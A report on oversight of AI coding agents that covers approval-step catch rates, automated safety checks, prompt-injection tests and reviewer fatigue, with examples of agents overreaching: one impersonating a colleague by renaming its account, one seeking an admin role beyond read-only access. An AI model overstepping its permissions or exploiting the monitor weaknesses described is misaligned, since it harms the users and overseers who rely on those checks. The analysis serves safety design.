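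### Choosing a policy from measured accuracy

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measure how often people are right when they see x, the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement is true. They call this accuracy V(x). This approach avoids modelling fatigue, trust or attention. The estimates must be calibrated, so that 70% of the statements rated 0.7 are true. An AI that decides alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The AI should decide when that probability is higher than V(x), and a person should decide otherwise.

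Economists call V a sufficient statistic because it is all the designer needs to know about how people behave. The approach assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability the AI gives them, not on how that probability is worded or which other cases the policy sends them.

In the first stage of their experiment, 1,501 American participants each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw calibrated estimates from GPT-4o, could search the web and earned money for accuracy. They were right 73.5% of the time, compared with the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. How they compared with the AI depended on how sure it was. When it was completely unsure (x = 0.5), people were right 62% of the time. When its estimate was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they did worse than the AI alone.

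People therefore gave the AI's confident estimates too little weight. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to people's overconfidence in their own information. They estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. An earlier study of radiologists found the opposite, so this explanation may not hold for professionals.

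The resulting policy lets the AI decide when its estimate is below 0.33 or above 0.69, and gives people the other statements along with the AI's estimate. The second stage compared this policy with four alternatives, using new participants.

| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people see its estimate on the rest | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; people judge the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
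| People decide everything and see a rough three-level estimate | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the exact estimate | 72.3% |
| People decide everything without an estimate | 68.9% |

The first-stage measurements predicted all five results to within 1.6 percentage points. The best policy also reduced the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimates on the rest made no detectable difference.

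However, the experiment did not test whether a lighter workload makes people more accurate, because each participant judged eight statements under every policy, regardless of how many the AI decided. If reviewers become less accurate as their queue grows, V depends on the escalation rate, and measurements taken under one policy could mislead a designer about another.

### Which approach suits rare, severe harms?

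| | Fatigue models (Zhang and colleagues; Turan) | Measured accuracy (Agarwal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | A curve of accuracy against workload, which both studies assumed | Many judgments with known answers at every level of the AI's estimate |
| Main assumption | Reviewers tire in the way the curve describes | Accuracy at a given estimate stays the same when the policy changes |
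| Fit with rare, severe harms | Can show the effect of overload, but its numbers depend on the assumed curve | Needs a cost for each kind of error, and very few harmful examples arise naturally |

An accuracy target has the same flaw as the basic learning-to-defer loss, because when bad requests are rare, approving almost any request without review counts as correct. Agarwal and colleagues note that designers can use other objectives. For an approval step, the team could measure the catch rate and false alarm rate at each level of the risk score and put them into the cost formula above.

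Those measurements are hard to collect. In the fact-checking experiment, about a third of the statements were false, so people saw plenty of both true and false ones. Real harmful requests are too rare to provide enough data, so the team would have to use seeded errors, which tend to raise the catch rate.

The measured approach is still the better starting point, because a team can check its numbers against its own reviewers. To allow for fatigue, the team should record where in the session each seeded error appeared. It could then split the errors into four groups, by high or low risk score and by early or late in the session, and compare them. At about 80 seeded errors per group, the number suggested earlier for a retest, the team would need about 320, or 16 weeks' worth. Until it has that many, it should keep each reviewer's daily number of prompts within the range it has already tested.

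### Sorting actions by severity and reversibility

Some actions could cause harm too severe for a team to wait 16 weeks or rely on a risk score. The team can sort these actions by how much damage they could do and whether that damage is reversible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that a team can reset a test database but can't unsend a message.

| | The team can undo it | The team can't undo it |
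|---|---|---|
| **Minor harm** | Let it run and keep a record | Let it run if its risk score is low |
| **Severe harm** | Make a backup first, then send it to a person if its risk score is high | Always send it to a person |

If 5% of the software team's actions are both severe and irreversible, reviewers must see 100 a week. At two minutes each, that takes a little over three hours and leaves room for 200 other reviews in the ten-hour budget. If the figure were 20%, reviewing these actions alone would exceed the budget, and the team would have to find more reviewers or let the agent do less.

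The team can also make some actions reversible. For example, software can hold outgoing emails and payments in a queue until they pass a check, so mistakes caught there don't need undoing. Restarting the agent from an earlier point is not enough, because that doesn't reverse what the agent has already done elsewhere, and the agent may repeat the action. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which agents that simply retried after losing a confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials.

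The sorting rule is weakest when a harmful action looks routine. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the next 81 turns waiting for a reply. Renaming an account looks like a minor change that anyone could reverse, so the rule would probably have allowed it. But nobody restored the name, and in a real company people might have sent that account messages meant for Alex.

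Random audits would rarely find such cases, so it is safer to classify an action by what it could affect than by how it is described. A clean-up script that has the password to the live database belongs with the severe actions, even if its stated purpose is to delete temporary files. If the team removes the password, the script can do much less damage, so it can run without review.

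## Calculating the safety margin

The software team's coding agent makes 104,000 requests a year, about 104 of them harmful, and the team will tolerate one harmful action a year. If the team installs an automated check like Anthropic's, keeps its human reviewers and lets either block a request, about 11 harmful actions a year would still get through, based on the closest published figures. The safety margin would then be less than 0.1, but it must be at least 1.

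### Setting the tolerable rate

A tolerable rate is a long-run average. If harmful actions occur independently at an average of one a year, the team has a 37% chance of a year with none, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. A team that would be alarmed by two in a year should therefore set a rate below one a year. Even at 0.1 a year, the team has a 63% chance of at least one harmful action in a decade.

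Expressing the rate as lost working time can help whoever has to approve it. In the earlier example, the organisation lost 50,000 minutes to a missed harm, or about 21 weeks of one person's work. Tolerating one missed harm a year means accepting that loss every year. A head of engineering who would refuse to budget for this should choose a lower rate.

Harms that differ greatly in severity need separate margins. Suppose four of the 104 harmful requests would destroy customer data and the rest would each waste a day. A single total counts every harm equally, so the team could meet its overall target and still lose customer data far too often. If the team would accept losing customer data once in 20 years, the tolerable rate for those four requests is 0.05 a year. For simplicity, the example below keeps a single tolerable rate of one a year.

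### Choosing cautious inputs

Each input to the residual harm rate could be worse than the team's best guess. For the number of requests, the team can use the highest volume it will allow. The base rate is harder to set. If the team audited 20,000 past requests and found 20 harmful ones, its best estimate would be one in 1,000, but the Wilson formula used earlier for catch rates gives a range of 0.65 to 1.54 per 1,000. A cautious team would therefore plan for about 160 harmful requests a year instead of 104, and even that is too low if the auditors overlooked some harm.

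The team must also count actions that no check examines. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's automated check doesn't examine file reads or edits inside the project folder. Anthropic points out that developers can review those edits through version control, which records changes to the code. Exempting the edits from the automated check is reasonable if someone does review them.

### What the two checks stop together

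The best evidence on the combined catch rate comes from the study in which Anthropic gave testers and its automated check the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The check stopped 937 and the testers stopped 143. Of the 1,053 commands, 137 were stopped by both, 800 by the check alone, six by the testers alone, and 110 by neither.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Check stopped it** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
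| **Check missed it** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either can block a command, together they stop 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, and miss 110.

The testers caught 13.6% of all the commands but only six of the 116 that the check missed, or about 5%. The lower figure measures how much protection a person adds as a backup, because the check would have stopped 137 of the testers' 143 catches anyway.

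Multiplying the two miss rates, as a designer without the overlap figures might, underestimates how often people and the check miss the same command. People missed 86.4% and the check missed 11.0%, so the product is 9.5%. Multiplying assumes that the two fail independently, in which case people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the check missed. They caught only six, so those commands were harder for people too. The 95% interval for six in 116 is 2.4% to 10.8%, which excludes the 13.6% expected under independence, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall.

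The error is small here, 9.5% against a true 10.4%, because the testers caught so little. With better reviewers, the error could be much larger.

A reviewer's credit could also be lower than 5% in practice. Someone who knows that a command has already passed an automated check may look less closely, much as mammogram readers looked less often at cancers the AI had not flagged.

The rule for combining the two checks matters as much as their accuracy. Suppose the automated check only issued a warning and a person always made the final decision. If the warnings had no effect, the testers would have stopped the same 143 commands and approved the 800 that only the automated check had caught. Warnings would probably make people stop more commands, but the team would have to measure how many.

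Anthropic's automated check has a similar trade-off. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage examines only those and can clear them. Because the second stage can only lift blocks, it makes the agent more convenient to use but lets more harm through. Anthropic reports that adding it cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by its employees, but raised the share of real harmful actions that the check missed from 6.6% to 17%.

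### The team's margin

The table applies the study's results to the team's 104 harmful requests. The cautious estimate uses the upper end of the 95% interval for the miss rate.

| Who can block a request | Miss rate | Harmful actions per year | Cautious estimate | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person only | 86.4% | 90 | 92 | 0.01 |
| Automated check only | 11.0% | 11.5 | 13.6 | 0.07 |
| Either | 10.4% | 10.9 | 12.9 | 0.08 |

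Without the allowance for uncertainty, the margin for the last row would be 1 ÷ 10.9, or 0.09. If the team keeps the allowance and plans for 160 harmful requests instead of 104, the cautious estimate rises to about 20 a year and the margin falls to 0.05. Using the worst plausible value of every input is stricter than a 95% bound, because the inputs are unlikely to all be that bad at once. A team with a margin close to 1 would need to combine the uncertainties more carefully, for example by simulating many possible values of each input. This team doesn't need to, because its margin is below 0.1 in every version of the calculation.

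Adding human reviewers to the automated check prevents about 0.6 harmful actions a year. If they spend 30 seconds on each request, reviewing every request takes about 870 hours a year, or nearly 1,500 hours for each harmful action prevented. Missing a harmful action means losing about 830 hours, so on these figures reviewing every request takes more time than it saves. Reviewing only a few severe actions could still be worthwhile, especially if reviewers have time to study them.

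When either the automated check or a reviewer can block a request, their false alarms also add up. An automated check that wrongly blocks 0.4% of acceptable requests stops about 400 a year, and reviewers who wrongly reject 3% stop about 3,100. The automated check's false alarms are more tolerable because the agent can usually find another way to do the task.

These two checks are therefore not enough to justify running the agent with its current permissions. The team would first have to reduce the residual harm rate to about one-thirteenth of the cautious estimate.

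### When test commands are easier than real harm

Even 0.08 may be too generous, because real harm is often less obvious than Anthropic's test commands. In the company's earlier evaluation, for example, the automated check missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send confidential data outside the company, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, a figure Anthropic calls "the honest number".

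At a miss rate of 17%, about 18 of the team's 104 harmful requests would get past the automated check. That rate is estimated from only 52 cases, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%. At the upper end, about 31 requests would get past, and the margin would be 0.03.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of realism, because the artificial attempts and the real actions involved different kinds of harm. Anthropic has also strengthened the check since then. However, the 52 real actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes harm that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to catch.

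In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. The request sounds like permission but doesn't cover that action. A staged command unrelated to the conversation lacks this ambiguity, so the team's seeded errors should include actions that go slightly beyond what the user asked for.

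Deliberate attacks need a separate test. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the check in response. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the stronger check caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. A team that changes a check should therefore repeat the old tests along with the new ones. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate for real work. Even at that rate, the check would miss about seven of the team's 104 harmful requests.

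A perfect result can also look stronger than it is. In a separate test, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack Claude with instructions hidden in web pages and other content, and none succeeded when the automated check was on. If the attempts were independent, the earlier rule of 3 ÷ n would put the true success rate below about 0.4%. But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If repeats of a scenario nearly always turn out the same way, the test is only slightly more informative than 72 attempts, which would put the limit at about 4%. Real attackers can also study a check and keep using whatever gets past it, so an average miss rate may greatly understate the harm they could do.

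### Closing the gap

With a cautious miss rate of 12.4%, the team can have only eight harmful requests a year and stay within its limit, but it now has 104. Reaching the limit through better reviewing alone would be hard. On the cautious estimate, the automated check misses 13.6 harmful requests a year, and people would have to catch about 93% of those. The testers caught 5%.

The team could instead make harmful requests rarer, limit what those requests can do, or add a check with different weaknesses. The table shows the effect of adding these changes one after another, with illustrative values for how well each works.

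| Change | Harmful requests that can still do lasting damage | Cautious estimate of those that pass | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 104 | 12.9 | 0.08 |
| A better agent makes half as many | 52 | 6.5 | 0.15 |
| Tighter permissions and backups also deal with 80% of the rest | 10.4 | 1.3 | 0.77 |
| A third check also stops half of what still passes | 10.4 | 0.65 | 1.5 |

A better model, clearer instructions or a narrower job could reduce the share of requests that are harmful. If this were the only change, the share would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 13,000. Reviewers may look less carefully as harmful requests become rarer, but that would make little difference here because they already catch so few.

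Withholding a permission from the agent works however tired the reviewer is. Anthropic describes an employee asking Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the automated check stopped it. If the agent's account had been unable to grant that role, the attempt would have failed without the check. Claude Code also has "hard denies", categories of action that its check is designed never to approve. To send code or passwords outside the company, for example, the user has to leave the automated mode or run the command personally. With such a rule, the check doesn't have to judge whether the user consented, which it tends to get wrong.

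Making an action reversible helps only if someone notices the damage and reverses it in time. For example, a database backup is useful only if the team discovers the deletion before the backup expires. The team should test recovery before removing a harm from the calculation.

A third check will add little if it reads the same text and makes the same mistakes as the others. The team could run a deletion in a copy of the system and list the files that disappear. This would reveal damage that a person or model may miss when reading the command. Anthropic gives its safeguards different information. One checks the content the agent reads for hidden instructions. Another judges the agent's actions and the user's messages but doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something.

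The team should test a third check on errors that the first two miss. At the rates above, only about one in ten seeded errors would get past both. To show with 95% confidence that the third check catches more than half of these errors, the team would need to test it on at least five and have it catch them all, so it would need to seed about 50 errors.

The changes can also interact. Tighter permissions may remove the most obvious dangers and leave subtler ones, which would raise the miss rate above 12.4%. The 1.5 in the last row is therefore a planning estimate, and the team needs to test the finished arrangement before relying on it.

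### Dependence in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers have long used human reliability analysis to estimate how often people fail and whether one failure makes another more likely. One of its most widely used methods is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for nuclear plants. Analysts divide a job into tasks, give each task a probability of human error, and combine the probabilities to estimate how often the whole job will fail.

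THERP doesn't simply multiply the probabilities when one task affects another. It has five levels of dependence, from zero, where the tasks fail independently, to complete, where failing the first guarantees failing the second. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, reduce the five to one formula:

probability of missing after an earlier miss = a + (1 − a) × ordinary miss rate

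Here a is the degree of dependence. For a backup reviewer, the formula simplifies to:

catch rate as a backup = (1 − a) × ordinary catch rate

In Anthropic's study, the testers' catch rate fell from 13.6% overall to 5.2% on the commands the check had missed. This implies that *a* is about 62%, between THERP's "high" and "complete" levels. Because the 5.2% is based on six catches, *a* could plausibly be from about 20% to 82%.

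The next table shows why this matters for a team with good reviewers. In this hypothetical case, the automated check misses 11.5 harmful requests a year and reviewers catch 80% of harmful requests overall.

| Dependence | a | Reviewers' catch rate as a backup | Harmful actions that pass per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 80% | 2.3 |
| Low | 5% | 76% | 2.8 |
| Moderate | 14.3% | 69% | 3.6 |
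| High | 50% | 40% | 6.9 |
| As in Anthropic's study | 62% | 30% | 8.0 |
| Complete | 100% | 0% | 11.5 |

A team that assumed independence would expect about two harmful actions a year and might get eight. However, THERP was designed for successive human actions, where one failure influences the next. Here the failures are probably dependent because some commands are hard for everyone to recognise, and the same degree of dependence may not apply to better reviewers.

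Yang and Park point out that THERP's percentages had no documented technical basis and that the handbook itself recommended revising them when data became available. Engineers have nevertheless used them unchanged for more than 40 years.

Yang and Park's attempt to replace them shows how hard that is. They used records of students starting up a simulated reactor, because professional operators rarely made mistakes on such a simple simulator. For eight pairs of actions, they estimated degrees of dependence from 20% to 100%, but each estimate came from 12 to 16 trials in which only one or two students failed both actions. Their preliminary analysis suggests that dependence is weaker when the two actions take place in different areas of the display, which slightly supports the idea that backup checks should look at different information.

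In 2021 the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, published a newer model for analysing how a first failure changes the situation in which people take later actions. Analysts could examine an approval step in the same way, looking for shared causes of failure, such as a misleading file name that both the check and the reviewer rely on.

Nuclear error probabilities are a poor guide to approval steps. Yang and Park's ordinary error probability of 0.001 comes from SPAR-H, another nuclear method, where it is the standard value for carrying out an action. Anthropic's testers failed more than 800 times as often. Carrying out a familiar step is a very different task from spotting a rare bad command among many good ones.

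### Operator credit in process safety

Chemical plants are a closer comparison, because their operators have to respond when an alarm warns of danger. Engineers often use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) to decide whether a plant has enough safeguards. They estimate how often a dangerous fault will occur, then multiply that rate by the probability that each independent layer of protection fails. They compare the resulting residual accident rate with a tolerable one, much as in the safety margin calculation.

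Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly when needed, which is a catch rate of 90%. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and continued monitoring of those arrangements, the probability can fall to 0.01 at best, a catch rate of 99%.

Engineers also limit how much risk reduction they credit to an operator without stronger evidence. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats an alarm and its operator as a low-integrity safeguard if they reduce risk by a factor of up to 10. Anyone who claims a larger reduction has to treat them as a safety instrumented system under the European version of IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for such systems. According to slides by the Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), IEC 61511 allows a factor of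 less than 10 for a plant's basic control system, including its operators' actions.

Even a factor of 10 has to be justified. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool for checking whether an operator's response justifies it, given the time available and the time needed to decide and act. Equipment failures also count toward the allowed probability of failure. Example calculations in *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* give alarm hardware a probability of failure on demand of 0.045 for ordinary equipment and 0.024 for safety-rated equipment. If the whole arrangement must fail no more than one time in ten, ordinary equipment leaves only about 0.055 for human error. The software that displays an approval prompt and enforces the answer can also fail, and the team should count those failures.

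If the software team borrowed the typical operator figure instead of using the overlap data, it would calculate 104 × 0.11 × 0.1, or about 1.1 harmful actions a year, and a margin of 0.87. With the best-case figure, the margin would be 8.7. With the measured 5% as a backup, the margin is only 0.09. Borrowing a respectable figure from another industry could therefore make an inadequate approval step look almost ten or even a hundred times safer than it is.

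The operator's figure is so much better partly because an alarm means that something is probably wrong, whereas nearly every approval prompt is for something harmless. The guidance HSE cites for safety alarms also calls for a simple written response to each alarm, training in that response, and proof that the operator can handle the workload. A developer asked to approve a hundred different commands a day has none of these unless the organisation provides them.

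Process engineers have doubts about their figures too. The Health and Safety Laboratory's slides say that IEC 61511 gives little or no help with including human factors in LOPA. In its guidance on alarm response, HSE declines to specify how reliable an operator is, and warns that methods for estimating reliability need expertise and are prone to user error. Still, a conventional limit prevents plants from claiming near-perfect operators without evidence. An approval team can set a similar limit by crediting people with no more than 90% reliability unless its own tests support a higher figure. If the tests show a lower figure, the team should use that instead.

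Designers can use HSE's advice on independence without borrowing any figures. When two safeguards are supposed to protect against each other's failures, HSE asks designers to consider whether they share power supplies, surroundings, maintenance or staff, and suggests using different technologies. For an approval step, this would mean asking whether the reviewer and the automated check depend on the same summary of what a command does.

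### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside that category. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, override their output and stop them safely. Oversight must also be "commensurate with the risks", the system's autonomy and the context in which people use it.

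Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to supply a high-risk AI system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, a tendency called automation bias. The article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, or any other numerical margin.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.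 The amendment left the wording of Article 14 unchanged.

Results for Mackworth's observers and for physicians trained in AI literacy suggest that awareness is probably a weak remedy for automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty to enable awareness will be hard to enforce. Reminding reviewers about the bias also does not reduce the number of prompts they receive, which may be more than they can read.

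Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose a fuller test, based on the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. The person must have the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job. A developer at a permission prompt has the power to stop any command, but one who can't tell what a script will do lacks the necessary knowledge, and one who is too bored to concentrate may lack control over their own actions. The four conditions help an organisation find out why its catch rate is low, but not how high it should be.

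The type of oversight also matters. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use "trivial monitoring" for arrangements in which a person can only let the machine proceed or halt it. Most permission prompts work this way. Chiodo and colleagues argue that such arrangements may be especially vulnerable to automation bias, fatigue and reviewers who lack the courage to say no. They criticise Article 14 of the EU AI Act for not distinguishing trivial monitoring from arrangements in which the person contributes to the decision along the way.

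When an AI system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that it is disproportionate. The value of the second person depends on how independent the two are. If each would catch 60% of false matches, together they would catch 84% if their errors were independent, but only 72% at THERP's "high" level of dependence. Checking separately helps, but two people looking at the same blurred photograph can still make the same mistake.

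*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily check whether human oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists and works, but needs evidence about how people behave to know whether anyone will press it in time. A measured catch rate and a safety margin would provide some of that evidence, although the Act doesn't require either. The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Article 14, and these could give more detail on what counts as proof.

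## Raising the catch rate: changes to the prompt, the reviewer's task and the team

If the software team's reviewers perform like Anthropic's testers, they will catch about 5% of the harmful requests that the automated check misses. Changes could raise that rate by helping reviewers tell harmful requests from acceptable ones (a higher d′), making them more willing to reject (a lower criterion), getting them to gather more evidence, or reducing their lapses of attention. A change that only makes them more willing to reject will also cause more false alarms, so the most useful studies counted people's mistakes both when the AI was wrong and when it was right.

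### Making reviewers think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think it through. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic pauses for this. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions but overlooked the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose an ingredient first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

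When the AI was wrong, forcing lowered the share of suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%, so the catch rate rose from 36% to 52%. But many who rejected the suggestion chose another wrong ingredient. Only 27% chose the right one with forcing, compared with 8% without it and 49% with no AI.

Accuracy across all meals was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). These averages imply that people also rejected more of the AI's correct suggestions, about 33% instead of 28%. On those figures, d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5 and c fell from about 0.5 to 0.2. Forcing seems to have made people slightly better at spotting bad advice and more willing to reject any advice.

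People found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted a design more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a team shouldn't choose a prompt by asking reviewers which they prefer.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into 373 people's decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry. They failed especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

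Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, asked 34 people to produce answers for a company's human resources department with help from a language model. Cognitive forcing improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the damage from statements the model made up. People often kept their own correct answer and added the AI's text to it, even when the two conflicted. A yes-or-no prompt prevents this mistake, but one that lets reviewers edit and approve would allow it.

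Deciding first is awkward at a permission prompt, because the developer has nothing to judge until the agent proposes a command. The developer could instead list the files and accounts the agent should need at the start of a task, and the prompt could highlight anything not on that list. The team would have to run its own test of this version.

### Giving doubtful cases more time

A longer review should help if people use the time to gather evidence. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, had 47 people predict whether students would pass a course after seeing an AI's prediction. Participants had to spend 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds on each case. In eight of the 36 cases, the experimenters had reversed a correct prediction. People disagreed with these false predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. In the other cases, they disagreed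 about 10% of the time however long they had, so the extra time did not simply make them disagree more with every prediction.

However, the experimenters had picked the eight cases because people had the knowledge to spot the error. The AI was also wrong, without any tampering, in seven of the other 28 cases. Even if every disagreement had fallen on one of those seven, people would have caught only about 40% of those errors.

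A second experiment, with 479 participants, gave people 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. The table shows how often people were right in the low-confidence cases where the AI was wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, this is also the catch rate for people who had the AI.

| Group | Right when the AI was wrong and unsure |
|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds for every case | 61.8% |
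| 17.5 seconds for every case | 36.4% |
| More time for low-confidence cases | 37.5% |
| The same, with a label showing whether confidence was low or high | 43.8% |

Extra time alone had almost no effect. The label alone may have produced the last group's improvement, which the experiment can't rule out because no group had the label without the extra time. Overall accuracy was 61% to 62% in every group. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the effect of time pressure on automation bias may depend on the task, so the software team can't use either experiment to predict how a delay would affect reviews of shell commands. Adding 15 seconds to each of 300 weekly reviews would take 75 minutes.

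### Warning reviewers that the AI makes mistakes

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in which people classified made-up tissue samples as healthy or diseased, based only on whether dark or light cells were in the majority. In the first phase, an AI gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong about ten, always the same kind. In the second phase, people classified 25 samples without the AI, which showed whether they had adopted its mistake.

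One group in the first experiment read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. In the other two experiments, the warning was only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third experiment added a group that never had the AI's help. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample on which the AI was wrong.

| Group | Experiment 1, AI on | Experiment 2, AI on | Experiment 3, AI on | Experiment 3, AI off |
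|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warned | 13% | 17% | 32% | 15% |
| Not warned | 29% | 30% | 35% | 24% |
| Never had the AI | | | 4% | 6% |

The warning roughly halved errors in the first two experiments but made almost no difference in the third while the AI was on. People without the AI made very few errors, so the samples themselves can't have been the problem.

The 15% and 24% error rates come from the second phase, when the AI was off and people had no recommendation to reject, so the gap between them doesn't show a higher catch rate. It suggests that a warning may stop people from carrying the AI's mistakes into later work, but it is small enough to be due to chance. Vicente and Matute point out that the unwarned group made significantly more errors than people who had never had the AI, while the warned group did not. This is weaker evidence than a clear difference between the warned and unwarned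 groups would be.

Underestimating the AI's error rate doesn't explain why people followed its mistakes. In the first experiment, people who received no warning estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, when the true figure was 17%. A warning may still lower their criterion or make them pay more attention. Displaying one takes almost no effort, so the team may as well do it, but shouldn't count on it to raise the catch rate. The warning should state the error rate rather than the success rate. In the same experiment, people who read that 80% of the recommendations were correct made errors 20% of the time, compared with 13% for the warned group, although the difference could be chance.

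### Explanations that make checking easier

Explanations have a mixed record partly because they can either help reviewers check an answer or make them more likely to accept it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats over-reliance as the result of a trade-off between effort and benefit, much like the earlier model of when a reviewer checks. In its five experiments, which involved 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task independently, according to *AI Watchdog*. Other research it cites found that explanations can increase acceptance even when the recommendation is wrong.

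Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder and says it holds temporary files. This gives the developer a reason to approve but no easier way to check whether it is true. A list of the files, with the date each was last opened, would make the claim easy to check. In the drift-diffusion model, the agent's reason pushes the marker towards "approve" whether or not the request is harmful, while the list raises the drift rate, v, because the developer gets more evidence from a few seconds of reading.

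### Showing what a command would do

Many permission prompts show a command and leave the reviewer to work out its effects. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to make an informed decision. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

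Taking more care doesn't help reviewers when harmful and harmless requests look the same, because d′ is then zero. The 31 reports don't show how often prompts are uninformative, because people rarely report prompts that caused no trouble. They also don't show how many of the users in them would have rejected a clearer request.

Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that lets an agent run a command but holds its changes in a separate area. The user then sees which files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed, and either keeps or discards the changes. Because nobody can take back a leaked password, the filesystem asks the user before the agent reads a sensitive file. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage themselves. In the other three, the filesystem held the changes for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as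 often as before and interrupted the user less. These results don't show how often a busy user would reject harmful changes left for review.

The method covers only files, so other actions need a description of their effects, which can be wrong. Yan built a classifier that reads a tool's name and documentation and labels what the tool can do, such as spend money or delete something. On 100 new tools, its main label matched the human one 90% of the time, but its full set of labels matched only 69% of the time. Where possible, a prompt should therefore report effects the software recorded in a trial run. Even accurate descriptions are not enough, since Yan's users who decided every action still approved 40% of the overreach despite plain-language prompts.

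The layout of the prompt matters because many reviewers read only part of it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. Some looked mainly at one detail, such as the named file (32%) or the command or title (25%). A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so reviewers may be less careful than they suggest.

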